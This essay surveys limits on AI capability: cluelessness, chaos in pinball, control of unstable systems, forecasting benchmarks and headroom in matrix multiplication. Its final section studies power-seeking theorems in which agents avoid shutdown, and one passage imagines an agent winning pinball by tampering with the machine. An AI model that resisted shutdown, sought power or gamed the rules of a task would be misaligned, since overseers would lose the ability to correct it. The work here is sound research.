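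Fred Feldman argued in 2006 that moving to expected value makes the problem worse. To compare two acts, we would have to estimate the expected value of each, and that means considering every possible future and its probability. No one can do such a calculation in practice. Greaves answers that we only need the difference between the two values. If the unforeseeable future is worth *V* on average whether or not we help the old lady, the difference is

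(V + 1) − V = 1

and we never have to calculate *V*. This is a good answer as long as *V* is the same for both acts. If an act changes *V* by an unknown amount, we have to estimate that change, and the practical difficulty returns.

### When the unknowns don't cancel

Greaves calls the harder cases *complex cluelessness*, where we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen effects will be much better than another's, other reasons to think that they will be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. The main example is a charity that distributes bed nets to protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators estimate how many young children's deaths the nets prevent. But saving children also affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetric,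 so we cannot assume that they balance.

Suppose a donation has a direct benefit of 1 unit, and its effect through population is either 10 units of benefit or 10 of harm. If benefit and harm are equally likely, the donation has an expected value of 1. But perhaps we can only infer from the evidence that the probability of benefit is between 40% and 60%. The expected value could then be anything from −1 to 3, and we can't say whether donating is better than doing nothing.

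Greaves considers several rules for such cases. A permissive rule allows an act unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so both donating and not donating are allowed. A strict rule forbids an act if an alternative is better at any probability in the range, so neither is allowed. Greaves concedes that a sceptic may be right to say we should simply settle on a single probability and act on it.

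*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) argues that a permissive rule conflicts with many of the rankings used in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) suggests judging people by how they reach decisions rather than by whether they choose the best act. On this view, someone who cannot work out the long-term effects of an everyday choice can rationally follow a rule of thumb that ignores them.

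## Does chaos put a ceiling on skill?

The driver with the lottery ticket could not choose a winning hand movement, because nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead. Some people conclude that chaos also limits how good any agent, however intelligent, can become at tasks involving such systems. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) argued this with a simplified pinball table. Gwern, who had already criticised the complexity argument, replied that a player does not need to predict a ball far ahead to control it.

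### Twelve bounces

Heninger's table has three disks near the top, each with a radius of 2 cm, arranged in a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. The table is flat and frictionless, so the ball rolls at a constant speed and changes direction only when it hits a disk. The aim is to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball hits a disk of radius *R*. Let *b* be the distance by which its path, extended straight, would miss the centre, and θ the angle between its path and the line from the centre to the point of impact. Then *b* = *R* sin θ, so a tiny shift d*b* in the path changes the angle by dθ = d*b*/(*R* cos θ).

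The ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrived, so a change of dθ in the angle of impact turns the outgoing path by 2dθ. The ball then travels at least the width of the gap, *L*, before it reaches the next disk. Over that distance, the original path and the shifted one move apart by at least

2L dθ = 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db

The last step holds because cos θ is never greater than 1. With *L* = 5 cm and *R* = 2 cm, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

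A starting error of 10^−10 metres, about the width of an atom, grows to about a millimetre after 10 bounces and to 5^12 × 10^−10 m = 2.4 cm after 12, which is more than the radius of a disk. So if one ball hits a disk in the middle, another that started an atom's width to the side could miss it.

Better measurement helps very little. Making the starting error a thousand times smaller gains only about four more bounces, since 5^4 is 625 and 5^5 is 3,125.

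Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows better than atomic precision for something as heavy as a steel ball, although Heninger argues otherwise. By a rough calculation, it would allow an error of about 10^−17 metres for an 80-gram ball. Even that precision would raise the limit only to about 22 bounces, and the roughness of the ball and disks would cause trouble long before then.

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, even with a perfect simulation and the best possible launcher. A superintelligence might beat people at predicting the first eight, which would take a precision of about 50 nanometres, but it would soon reach the same limit. Heninger also claims that an agent that cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. On this view, chaos limits what an agent can do as well as what it can predict.

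### What good players do

Gwern disputes the inference from limits on prediction to limits on skill, not the geometry. Nobody touches the ball in Heninger's calculation, so we cannot infer from it how well a player could do. Gwern also asks whether a limit of 13 bounces, or 1,200, would have led Heninger to a different conclusion. If not, the limit of 12 bounces is not evidence for that conclusion.

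On a real pinball table, professionals catch the ball with the flippers, the small bats at the bottom. They then shoot it up a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns it to the flippers, so the ball rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. According to Gwern, professionals can go for days without losing a ball, and they stop mainly because they get tired.

Heninger describes the same strategy but takes it as evidence that chaos matters. He argues that players avoid the disks because they cannot predict the ball there. Gwern replies that avoiding such places is how control usually works, and that only a fool gets into situations that require genius when there is an easier way to the same result. If the task is to launch the ball and keep it among the disks without touching it again, chaos does put a very low ceiling on skill, but the derivation gives no ceiling for scoring points.

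Gwern illustrates this with an agent that has two possible actions. One leads to a world so chaotic that nobody can predict even the next step, and the other earns the highest possible reward. The best policy is always to choose the second action, so the agent never has to learn anything about the chaos. Similarly, a Go program can beat every professional without being able to predict with certainty which of two professionals will win a game.

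An agent that badly wanted a high score could also ignore the rules, like the superintelligence that sabotages its opponent at tic-tac-toe. Gwern suggests steering the ball with a magnet, opening the back of the machine to change its settings, or sticking false numbers over the display.

### Three ways to control an unstable system

Gwern also claims more generally that speed, accurate prediction and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. For example, an agent that reacts very fast can manage with rough predictions and weak interventions.

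Suppose a device could measure the pinball after every bounce and correct its path to within 0.1 mm. If errors grow fivefold per bounce, the ball would be about 0.5 mm off course at the next disk, where the device would correct it again. The ball could keep bouncing between the disks indefinitely, even though 0.1 mm is a million times coarser than the atomic precision that gave only 12 bounces.

*Feedback control* means measuring a system, comparing it with the target, pushing it towards the target, and repeating before the error grows too large to correct. Gwern gives the example of experimental fusion reactors, where fast but fairly simple control systems hold a plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. Another example is a robot that wins at rock-paper-scissors without modelling how its opponent thinks. It uses a high-speed camera to detect which shape the opponent's hand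 is forming, then makes the winning shape in time.

Feedback fails if it comes too late. If the pinball device relied on measurements three bounces old, its 0.1 mm error would grow to 5^4 × 0.1 = 62.5 mm by the next bounce, more than the width of a disk.

Some systems can be stabilised without measuring anything. A rigid pendulum normally falls over if someone stands it upside down. But if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, it stays upright. Andrew Stephenson described this in 1908, and the physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained it in 1951. The vibration makes the rod lean slightly further at the moments when the pivot's motion pushes it back towards upright than at the moments when it pushes it over, so on average the rod returns to the upright position. For a light rod of length *l* with a weight at the end, the condition is

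(aω)² > 2gl

Here *a* is how far the pivot moves in each direction, ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A 10 cm rod whose pivot moves 0.5 cm each way needs about 45 vibrations per second. An upside-down pendulum is unstable rather than chaotic, but fast vibration can also hold up a double pendulum, which moves chaotically when it swings freely.

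A third method uses chaos itself. The mathematician John von Neumann imagined that small pushes in the right places could turn every unstable motion into a stable one. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* recounts that the physicist Freeman Dyson considered this a mistake. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke worked out how to stabilize chaotic systems with small pushes, and experiments soon confirmed that their method, known as OGY, works.

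A chaotic system typically passes close to infinitely many repeating cycles, but it never settles into one because they are all unstable. The controller picks a cycle, waits until the system comes near it, and then slightly adjusts a setting, such as a voltage. As *Improved control of delayed measured systems* explains, the size of the adjustment is proportional to the system's distance from the chosen cycle.

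For example, suppose a number *x* between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced with *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*), where *r* is 3.9. The results jump around chaotically. The number 0.7436 would repeat forever, but near it each step multiplies any error by about 1.9. If *x* is 0.7486, which is 0.0050 too high, the next result is 0.7340, which is 0.0096 too low. If the controller raises *r* to 3.95 for that one step, the next result is instead 0.7434, only 0.0002 too low.

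A controller that can change *r* by at most 0.05 can do this only when *x* is within about 0.005 of the target, so it may have to wait about a hundred steps to begin. In a simulation in *Almost Periodicity in Chaos* (2017), where this rule made a larger system chaotic, control began at about time 53 and lasted until about 148, when chaos returned. *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos* warns that noise can also push a controlled system far from its cycle.

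Small corrections are enough to control a chaotic system because it is so sensitive. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) notes that small adjustments can only slightly change a stable cycle, but in a chaotic system they let the controller choose between very different cycles. Researchers have used the method on a vibrating magnetic ribbon, a laser, an electrical circuit, a loop of heated fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction, though it often took a long time to work. *Fuzzy Control of Chaos* describes a variant that does not need a model of the system.

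The three methods make different demands:

| Method | Speed | Sensing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the pinball | A correction at every bounce | The ball's path, to about 0.1 mm | A way to push the ball |
| Kapitza's pendulum | About 45 vibrations per second for a 10 cm rod | None | The pivot |
| OGY | Typically one small correction per cycle, after a wait | The distance from the chosen cycle | One setting that affects the system |

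### Systems out of reach

Control still requires some prediction. The pinball device has to predict where a push will send the ball over the next 5 cm. A vibrating pivot makes no predictions, but its designer had to work out in advance that the vibration would keep the rod upright.

The controller must also keep tracking and correcting the system. If the pinball device broke down, its last error of 0.1 mm would grow wider than a disk after four bounces. After the hand movement at breakfast, the delivery driver cannot track its effects through the atmosphere or correct them during the following year, so Gwern's reply does not help with the lottery.

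Controlling the weather would be far harder than controlling a laser. The simplest form of OGY handles errors that grow in one direction, but errors in the atmosphere grow in many, so a controller would have to measure and push in many places at once. OGY also only holds a system on a cycle that already exists, so it cannot produce every outcome a controller might want.

Gwern argues that instability makes systems easy to influence as well as hard to predict, and that a system that is extremely sensitive at some points must be insensitive at others. An agent could then concentrate on avoiding the sensitive points. A pinball table does have predictable parts, such as its ramps, but not every chaotic system does. In the earlier example of repeatedly doubling a number, errors grow equally fast whatever the number is.

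There are also usually many places to intervene. People who cannot steer a hurricane can change tax and insurance rules decades earlier, so that fewer people live on the coast when it arrives. This achieves much of what controlling the storm would have achieved. Intervening elsewhere helps whenever a goal can be reached in several ways, but not when the goal depends on one particular chaotic event that the person cannot influence.

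Other agents can also interfere. A rival who reacts faster can cancel a small push before its effects grow, and someone who suspects manipulation can make some choices by tossing a coin.

### When a long forecast is worth having

Gwern also cites an economic model of the choice between short-range and long-range forecasts, from Millner and Heyen's *Prediction* (2018). In the model, a decision-maker can adjust a choice every period but pays for each change. Suppose a delivery firm chooses how many vans to run each month. If it has *X* vans when the ideal number is θ, it loses ½(*X* − θ)². Changing the number of vans by *d* costs ½α*d*², where α measures how expensive changes are.

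Since this cost grows with the square of the change, early warning is valuable. Adding ten vans in one month costs 50α, while adding one a month for ten months costs 5α. This seems to favour long-range forecasts, especially if the distant future is very uncertain. When Millner and Heyen ignored that one forecast can replace another, they found that long-range forecasts could be worth more than short-range ones.

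But the firm gets new forecasts every month, so if its forecast for next year is wrong, it will get a more accurate one before next year arrives. To allow for this, Millner and Heyen gave the decision-maker a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among forecasts for different distances ahead. The decision-maker put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into those more than ten periods ahead, even when changes were very expensive.

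Their formula for the best choice helps explain this. With α = 3, which they consider fairly large, and future losses discounted by 5% per period, the firm should set its new number of vans to a weighted average of the old number and the expected ideal numbers for this month and later ones. The old number gets 58% of the weight, the expected ideal for this month 19%, for next month 11%, and for the month after 6%. The ideal for ten months ahead gets less than 0.05%.

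The result depends on the planner being able to adjust. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) contrasts such planners with farmers, who choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot change it if the weather is bad. Farmers therefore need a forecast for the whole season. Someone who launches Heninger's ball and may not touch it again is in the same position.

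The model only partly supports Gwern's reply. Its decision-maker adapts to a changing environment but cannot influence it, so the model shows that adaptation can replace long forecasts but doesn't show that control can. In the model, losses also grow smoothly and there is always another period in which to adjust, so it does not cover plans in which a single mistake is final.

### Longer horizons in training

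Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, found that only part of the difficulty of learning a task grows in proportion to how far ahead the agent must look. They trained neural networks to label handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct label. Every digit was random, so a label had no effect on what came next. The training method still gave each label credit for later rewards too, over a horizon *h* that they varied from 1 to 256 steps. A longer horizon added more noise, because most of those rewards had nothing to do with the label.

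The number of labelling attempts a network needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly

N = A + B × h

*A* is the number of attempts due to the task itself, here recognising digits, and *B* × *h* is the number added by having to work out which action earned which reward. If *A* were 1,000,000 and *B* were 10,000, raising the horizon from 1 to 100 would roughly double the total number of attempts instead of multiplying it by 100. The fit was worse for short horizons and large networks.

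Once the horizon is long enough, doubling it roughly doubles the computation at which a given network size is best, but does not change the exponent that relates the best network size to computation. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training AI agents for tasks with many steps, still cites this result.

Gwern suggests that pinball may have a large *A* and a small *B*. Learning to handle the ball and understand the table's many rules is difficult, but once players have learned this, the effects of chaos a hundred steps later hardly matter. This is plausible for pinball, and Gwern thinks it may be true of most real tasks. But the experiment is weak evidence for that. It measured how much training was needed, not the highest skill an agent could reach. And since the labels had no effect on later digits, mistakes could not grow. Hilton and colleagues point out that the steps are not independent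 in most environments.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Another common reply is that arguments from chaos prove too much. In simplified form, the argument is that agents need predictions to plan, and chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, so even a superintelligence could plan only to a limited extent and would not be much more capable than people.

But the premises apply to human planning as much as to superintelligence. Someone could have used them ten thousand years ago to argue that people would never achieve much more than they already had. Although the weather is still chaotic, people have since travelled to the moon and learned to live in Antarctica.

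Heninger anticipates a version of this objection, asking how some people can be much better at pinball than others if the ball is unpredictable. The better players avoid the chaotic part of the table. A machine could do the same, and might find predictable routes that people have missed.

Chaos puts the ceiling near the human level only if people have already discovered almost all the predictable structure in the world and there is no way to avoid or alter the chaotic systems. The first condition is hard to believe, because it implies that human science and technology have little further to go. But past human success does not show how much predictable structure is left for a machine to find.

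Heninger is still right that chaos firmly limits predictions of a system that nobody can influence, and any plan that depends on those predictions. No intelligence could launch the ball so that it hits a chosen disk on the thirtieth bounce. But Gwern is right that this doesn't limit skill in general, because an agent can often make corrections along the way or choose a more predictable way to reach its goal.

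## How much room is there between the best humans and the optimum?

Intractability and chaos limit skill more in some tasks than in others, and the room for machines to surpass the best humans also varies widely. Tic-tac-toe leaves no room, because a careful person already plays it perfectly. For a few harder tasks, mathematicians have proved what the optimum is, so we can measure how close people have come to it. For most tasks, including forecasting and running a company, nobody knows the optimum, and people disagree about how far it might be from the best human performance.

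### Rubik's Cube

A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions. In 2010 Tomas Rokicki, Herbert Kociemba, Morley Davidson and John Dethridge proved that 20 moves are enough to solve it from any position, counting any turn of one face as a move. The calculation would have taken a single computer about 35 years. A few positions need all 20 moves, but most need 17 or 18.

In fewest-moves Rubik's Cube competitions, people get an hour to find a short solution without a computer. The best competitors average about 20 moves over three attempts, two or three more than the minimum for a typical position. In 2019 Sebastiano Tronto found a solution with 16 moves. About one position in 400 has a shorter solution than that, so his was probably optimal or very close to it. A computer can beat these competitors on most positions, but only by a few moves.

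There is much more room if the goal is speed. The fastest people solve a Rubik's Cube in about three seconds and use far more moves than necessary, because they have no time to look for a shorter solution. In 2025 a robot built by Purdue University students solved one in 0.103 seconds, and nobody has proved a minimum time.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, the textbook method adds up *n* products for each of the n² entries in the result, which takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. The entries can themselves be blocks of numbers, so a program can use the same method to multiply the blocks. With 1,024 rows and columns, it can repeat this ten levels deep, which takes 7^10 multiplications, or about 282 million,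 compared with about 1.07 billion for the textbook method.

The number of steps in Strassen's method grows like n^2.81. The *exponent of matrix multiplication* is the lowest power that methods can get arbitrarily close to. It cannot be below 2, because the result has n² entries. By 1990 researchers had shown that it is at most about 2.376. Progress then almost stopped, and in 2026 the record was 2.371177, less than 0.005 lower. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist François Le Gall called the improvements since 1987 small and extremely difficult to obtain.

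In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated proofs that lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.258 and then to 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) turned the argument into an explicit algorithm that works by multiplying polynomials (expressions such as 3 + 2z + 5z²).

When a program has to multiply one polynomial by many others, Pass gets *c* + 2 results from *c* multiplications. The program encodes *c* + 1 of the polynomials as *c* differences between neighbours. When it shifts and adds the products of these differences, everything cancels except the first and last results, and the program can then work out the others one by one. The encoded polynomials are slightly longer than the originals, which uses up the saving. But the sum has a gap between the two remaining results, and the useful part of one more product fits there without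 making anything longer.

Repeating the trick in many variables gives methods with exponents as close as we like to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With *c* = 10, this is about 2.367, slightly better than the old record. With *c* = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as *c* grows. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives another proof, which works in every number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proves that its version of these ingredients cannot be combined to reach a lower exponent.

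On 24 November, OpenAI ruled out a better method of this kind with a second AI-generated proof. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) explains that any exact method using only the four arithmetic operations needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. The proof starts with a network that sorts a list and compares neighbours to find repeated entries. If the exponent were below 9/4, someone could compress many such networks so far that they would break a known limit on finding repeated entries. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun has claimed that the exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's proof.

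The exponent of 9/4 is superhuman because it is far below anything researchers had achieved in more than 50 years of work. It is also optimal, because no lower exponent is possible. Until November, nobody knew how far the best known exponent was from the optimum. The true exponent could have been anywhere from 2 to the best known value, and many researchers expected it to be 2. The record before October turned out to be 0.121 above the optimum, about a third of the largest possible gap.

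### Why an optimal exponent is not a fastest program

As with the new 3SUM and APSP algorithms, a better exponent does not mean a faster program at realistic sizes. Pass calls the new matrix algorithm "galactic", meaning that its constant factors are enormous, and IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) points out that speed also depends on memory access and chip design. If the new algorithm needed 10^30 × n^2.25 steps (an invented constant) and the textbook method needed n³, the new algorithm would be faster only for matrices with more than 10^40 rows.

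The theorem gives only a weak bound for small matrices. The textbook method multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 64 multiplications, and using Strassen's trick twice takes 49. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found a way to do it with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The new lower bound is only 12, so we can't tell from it whether 48 can be improved. The exponent can't be lowered any further, but we still don't know how much fast programs could improve.

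### Does intelligence help less with long-term goals?

Heninger and Johnson point out that headroom can be small either because people already do a task almost perfectly or because the task is too unpredictable for even a superintelligence to do well. A commenter on their post replied that there is ample room above human ability even for an AI that is far from omniscient, such as one that imitates ten trillion unusually smart people, each thinking 100 times as fast as normal.

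Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that unpredictability leaves little room to improve on the best humans at long-term strategy. As in weather forecasting, a sophisticated model's advantage over a simple rule shrinks as the predictions reach further ahead. Barak and Edelman therefore expect extra intelligence to help an engineer more than a chief executive. Others can test a bridge design before it is built, but it may take years to find out whether a company's strategy works.

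They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They think the AI chief executive would have little or no advantage. The comparison is fair because people competing with an advanced AI would have AI tools of their own.

As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests, compiled by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues:

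| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
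| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but had lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, companies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

AI Impacts replies that the data would look the same if leaders also needed other skills, such as charisma. Suppose intelligence and charisma matter equally, and a board must choose between two candidates. The first is 3 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence but average in charisma. The second is 1 above in intelligence and 2.5 above in charisma. The board should choose the second, who has the higher total, even though either candidate would do the job better with more intelligence.

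The table also contains some evidence against Barak and Edelman. Chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, and those who run the largest firms score almost as high as lawyers. If long horizons and large numbers of people made intelligence less useful, we might expect the opposite. The data only compare people with each other, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

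AI Impacts also argues that how chaotic a system is matters, as well as how far ahead someone has to plan. Even in a chaotic system, finding good rules of thumb and learning when to use them can take a lot of skill. AI Impacts accepts that each extra unit of intelligence may help less in such a system, but this makes a superintelligence's advantage smaller without bringing it close to zero. People are also bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. One commenter under Barak and Edelman's essay wrote that their argument fails if an AI can find even one long-term strategy with a large advantage.

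### Forecasting as a test

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that some tasks have a high *irreducible error*, meaning error that remains however good the forecaster is, and that people are already close to this limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

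In the second quarter of 2025, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. *Q2 AI Benchmark Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) reports that the professionals won by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI might pass the professionals by the middle of 2027.

The bots caught up sooner than that. In the spring 2026 comparison, ten professionals answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter (Metaculus). The difference in scores was small. It was small again on questions from May to August, for which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) puts the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year before the spring comparison, the professionals had led by 20 points.

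Other results point the same way. In September 2026 AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants that no AI had won before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had announced a similar result on its own benchmark. (Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records.)

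None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams, and a tie with ten professionals is consistent with that. The Metaculus Cup is a weaker test of their claim, because it ranks individual entrants and a single season's ranking depends partly on luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

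### A low ceiling or an unfinished climb?

A tie between people and bots could mean that both have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or that the bots are passing the human level on their way to a much higher one. The 2026 results are consistent with both explanations, partly because forecasting scores are slow to separate good forecasters from perfect ones.

A common way to score a forecast is to take the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the best possible use of the evidence gives an event a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 70% gets an average score of

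0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Another forecaster, who says 60%, averages 0.22. Almost all of that error is irreducible, and chance variation can easily obscure the remaining 0.01. If every question were like this one, it would take more than 300 questions to show the difference with reasonable confidence, but the spring comparison used 99.

Some evidence suggests that the optimum is only slightly better than the best humans. Some questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and the forecasters see the current market price. *The copier line* found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. The price may already be close to the best possible forecast, though the test may also be too noisy to reveal a small improvement.

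The evidence that forecasts can still improve seems stronger. The bots closed a gap of 20 points in about a year, and they still have flaws that developers can fix. *Tetlock Among the Machines* mentions web pages that people can read but bots cannot. Skill also varies widely among people. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished what would happen from what would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. But none of this shows how much better forecasts could get.

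If the bots led professionals by 20 points in 2027, that would show professionals had not been near the limit. If the bots instead stayed level with them for several years while AI kept improving at other tasks, it would become much more plausible that the limit is close to professional performance.

These contests also leave out much of what a decision-maker needs. Most of the questions resolve within months, so they hardly test Barak and Edelman's claim about strategies that take years. A government choosing a policy also needs to know what would happen under each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts thought it was still behind the top superforecasters in November 2026.

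### Why some experts are hardly better than beginners

Experts may do badly in a field because little improvement is possible, or because the field is hard to learn. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on how people become experts and what this implies for AI. With practice, experts learn to recognise what kind of situation they are in, what should happen next and what to do about it. In one example, a fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect, and the room was strangely hot and quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why. The floor then collapsed, because the main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about.

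Practice builds this kind of skill only if people find out how well they did. Sotala cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists weather forecasters, chess masters, accountants and livestock judges among the professions that perform well, and clinical psychologists, court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those that perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while a parole officer may wait years to find out and never learns what would have happened to the people who stayed in prison.

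Weather forecasters are on the good list even though the atmosphere is chaotic, so chaos alone does not explain where human expertise fails. Some of the fields on the bad list may have a lot of room for improvement that people could not achieve because they lacked feedback. An AI can get some of this feedback in ways that people cannot, because people cannot forget what has already happened. Forecasting companies give their bots snapshots of old data, let them predict past events, and then wipe their memory and try again with different instructions (Hindustan Times).

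Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but notes that people may not be close to them, and concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. This conclusion fits the evidence better than the idea that the ceiling happens to lie just above the best people in every field.

### Small leads and large distances

Even a little headroom can decide a contest. The forecaster who said 70% scored only 0.01 better than the one who said 60%. But if a prediction market also puts the chance at 60%, the better forecaster can spend 60 cents on a share that is worth 70 cents on average, because it pays $1 if the event happens.

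If this forecaster stakes a quarter of the available money each time, a win multiplies the total by 7/6 and a loss by 3/4. After 500 such bets with 350 wins, the total grows about 49,000-fold, which turns $35 into $1.7 million. This assumes that the bets are independent and that the market is large enough to take them. A developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi (Hindustan Times). We know of this case because it was one of the most successful in Kalshi's history, so it doesn't show what a typical AI trader would earn.

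A machine can outcompete people while still being far from the optimum. Suppose a perfect firm could deliver a parcel for 40p, the best human-run firm does it for £1, and an AI-run firm does it for 90p. The AI firm is five times as far from the optimum as from its human rival, but it still wins every contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Chess engines beat every human even though they still make mistakes, and OpenAI's exponent of 2.258 broke the human record although it was not optimal.

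Human opponents benefit from a machine's mistakes only if they can find and exploit them before they lose, as people did with the ring strategy against Go programs. If the headroom is large, the machine could also get further ahead.

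## Which arguments about AI risk and alignment need an optimal agent?

Researchers often reason about optimal agents because their behaviour is easier to work out mathematically, but a proof about an optimal agent may not apply to a machine that is only superhuman. Some well-known arguments about AI fail unless the agent is optimal, while others need only a fairly competent one.

### Do most goals lead to power-seeking?

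Many researchers worry that an advanced AI would try to gain power over people whatever its goal was, because power helps with almost any goal. Even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch coffee once it's switched off. Staying on is an example of a *convergent instrumental goal*, a goal that is useful for achieving many other goals.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim for optimal policies. Take a robot that can go to the workshop, go to the garden or shut down for good, and that stays wherever it ends up. Suppose it values one of these outcomes at 10, another at 5 and the third at 0. Shutdown gets the 10 in two of the six possible assignments, so an optimal robot shuts down in those two and stays on in the other four. If the robot could go to 99 places instead of two,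 and gave every outcome a different value, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the assignments.

The theorem extends this counting to agents that keep moving and collecting rewards. Suppose turning right leads to a region with the same layout as the region on the left, plus some extra places. Then for any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards make turning right optimal as make turning left optimal. In the video game Pac-Man, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids running straight into a ghost, since it can do more by staying alive.

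Turner and colleagues measure the power that a state *s* gives an agent by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now, and V* is the highest total reward available from *s* onwards when each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The formula leaves out the current reward, which the agent can no longer affect, and converts the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that has shut down gets 1/2 on average, because it stays in one state. A robot that can settle in the better of two states gets 2/3 on average.

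The proof assumes a finite world and an agent that sees all of it and decides perfectly. Turner and colleagues note that in complex environments "even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal". Critics objected that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and that studying it reveals little about agents that rely on learned habits. Turner at first replied that a superintelligence would not miss a better plan that people can easily see, such as staying switched on, which is the idea of efficiency relative to humans. Turner later accepted the criticism and called optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

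### Power-seeking by imperfect agents

The counting argument does not need optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces it with a much weaker property. A way of making decisions is *retargetable* away from shutdown if every setting of its parameters that leads to shutdown can be rearranged into one that leads elsewhere. If each of those settings has *n* such rearrangements, and no two settings share one, at least *n* times as many settings lead away from shutdown as lead to it. The robot's value for shutdown can be swapped with its value for the workshop or the garden, so *n* is 2, which matches the count of four assignments that lead away from shutdown and two that lead to it.

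The result doesn't require a clever agent. A program with one setting, a whole number from 1 to 6, is retargetable with *n* = 5 if it shuts down at 1 and stays on at every other value. A program that always shuts down is not retargetable. The result also covers satisficers, which accept any outcome that is good enough.

Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge to argue that better learning algorithms are easier to retarget by changing their rewards. An older algorithm, DQN, never learns to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards will make it leave. A better algorithm might learn to pick up the key in the first room or to fetch a sword from a room further on. It stays in the first room if the key is worth more and leaves if the sword is worth more. By the same reasoning, an AI must be fairly capable before any choice of goal could lead it to resist shutdown successfully.

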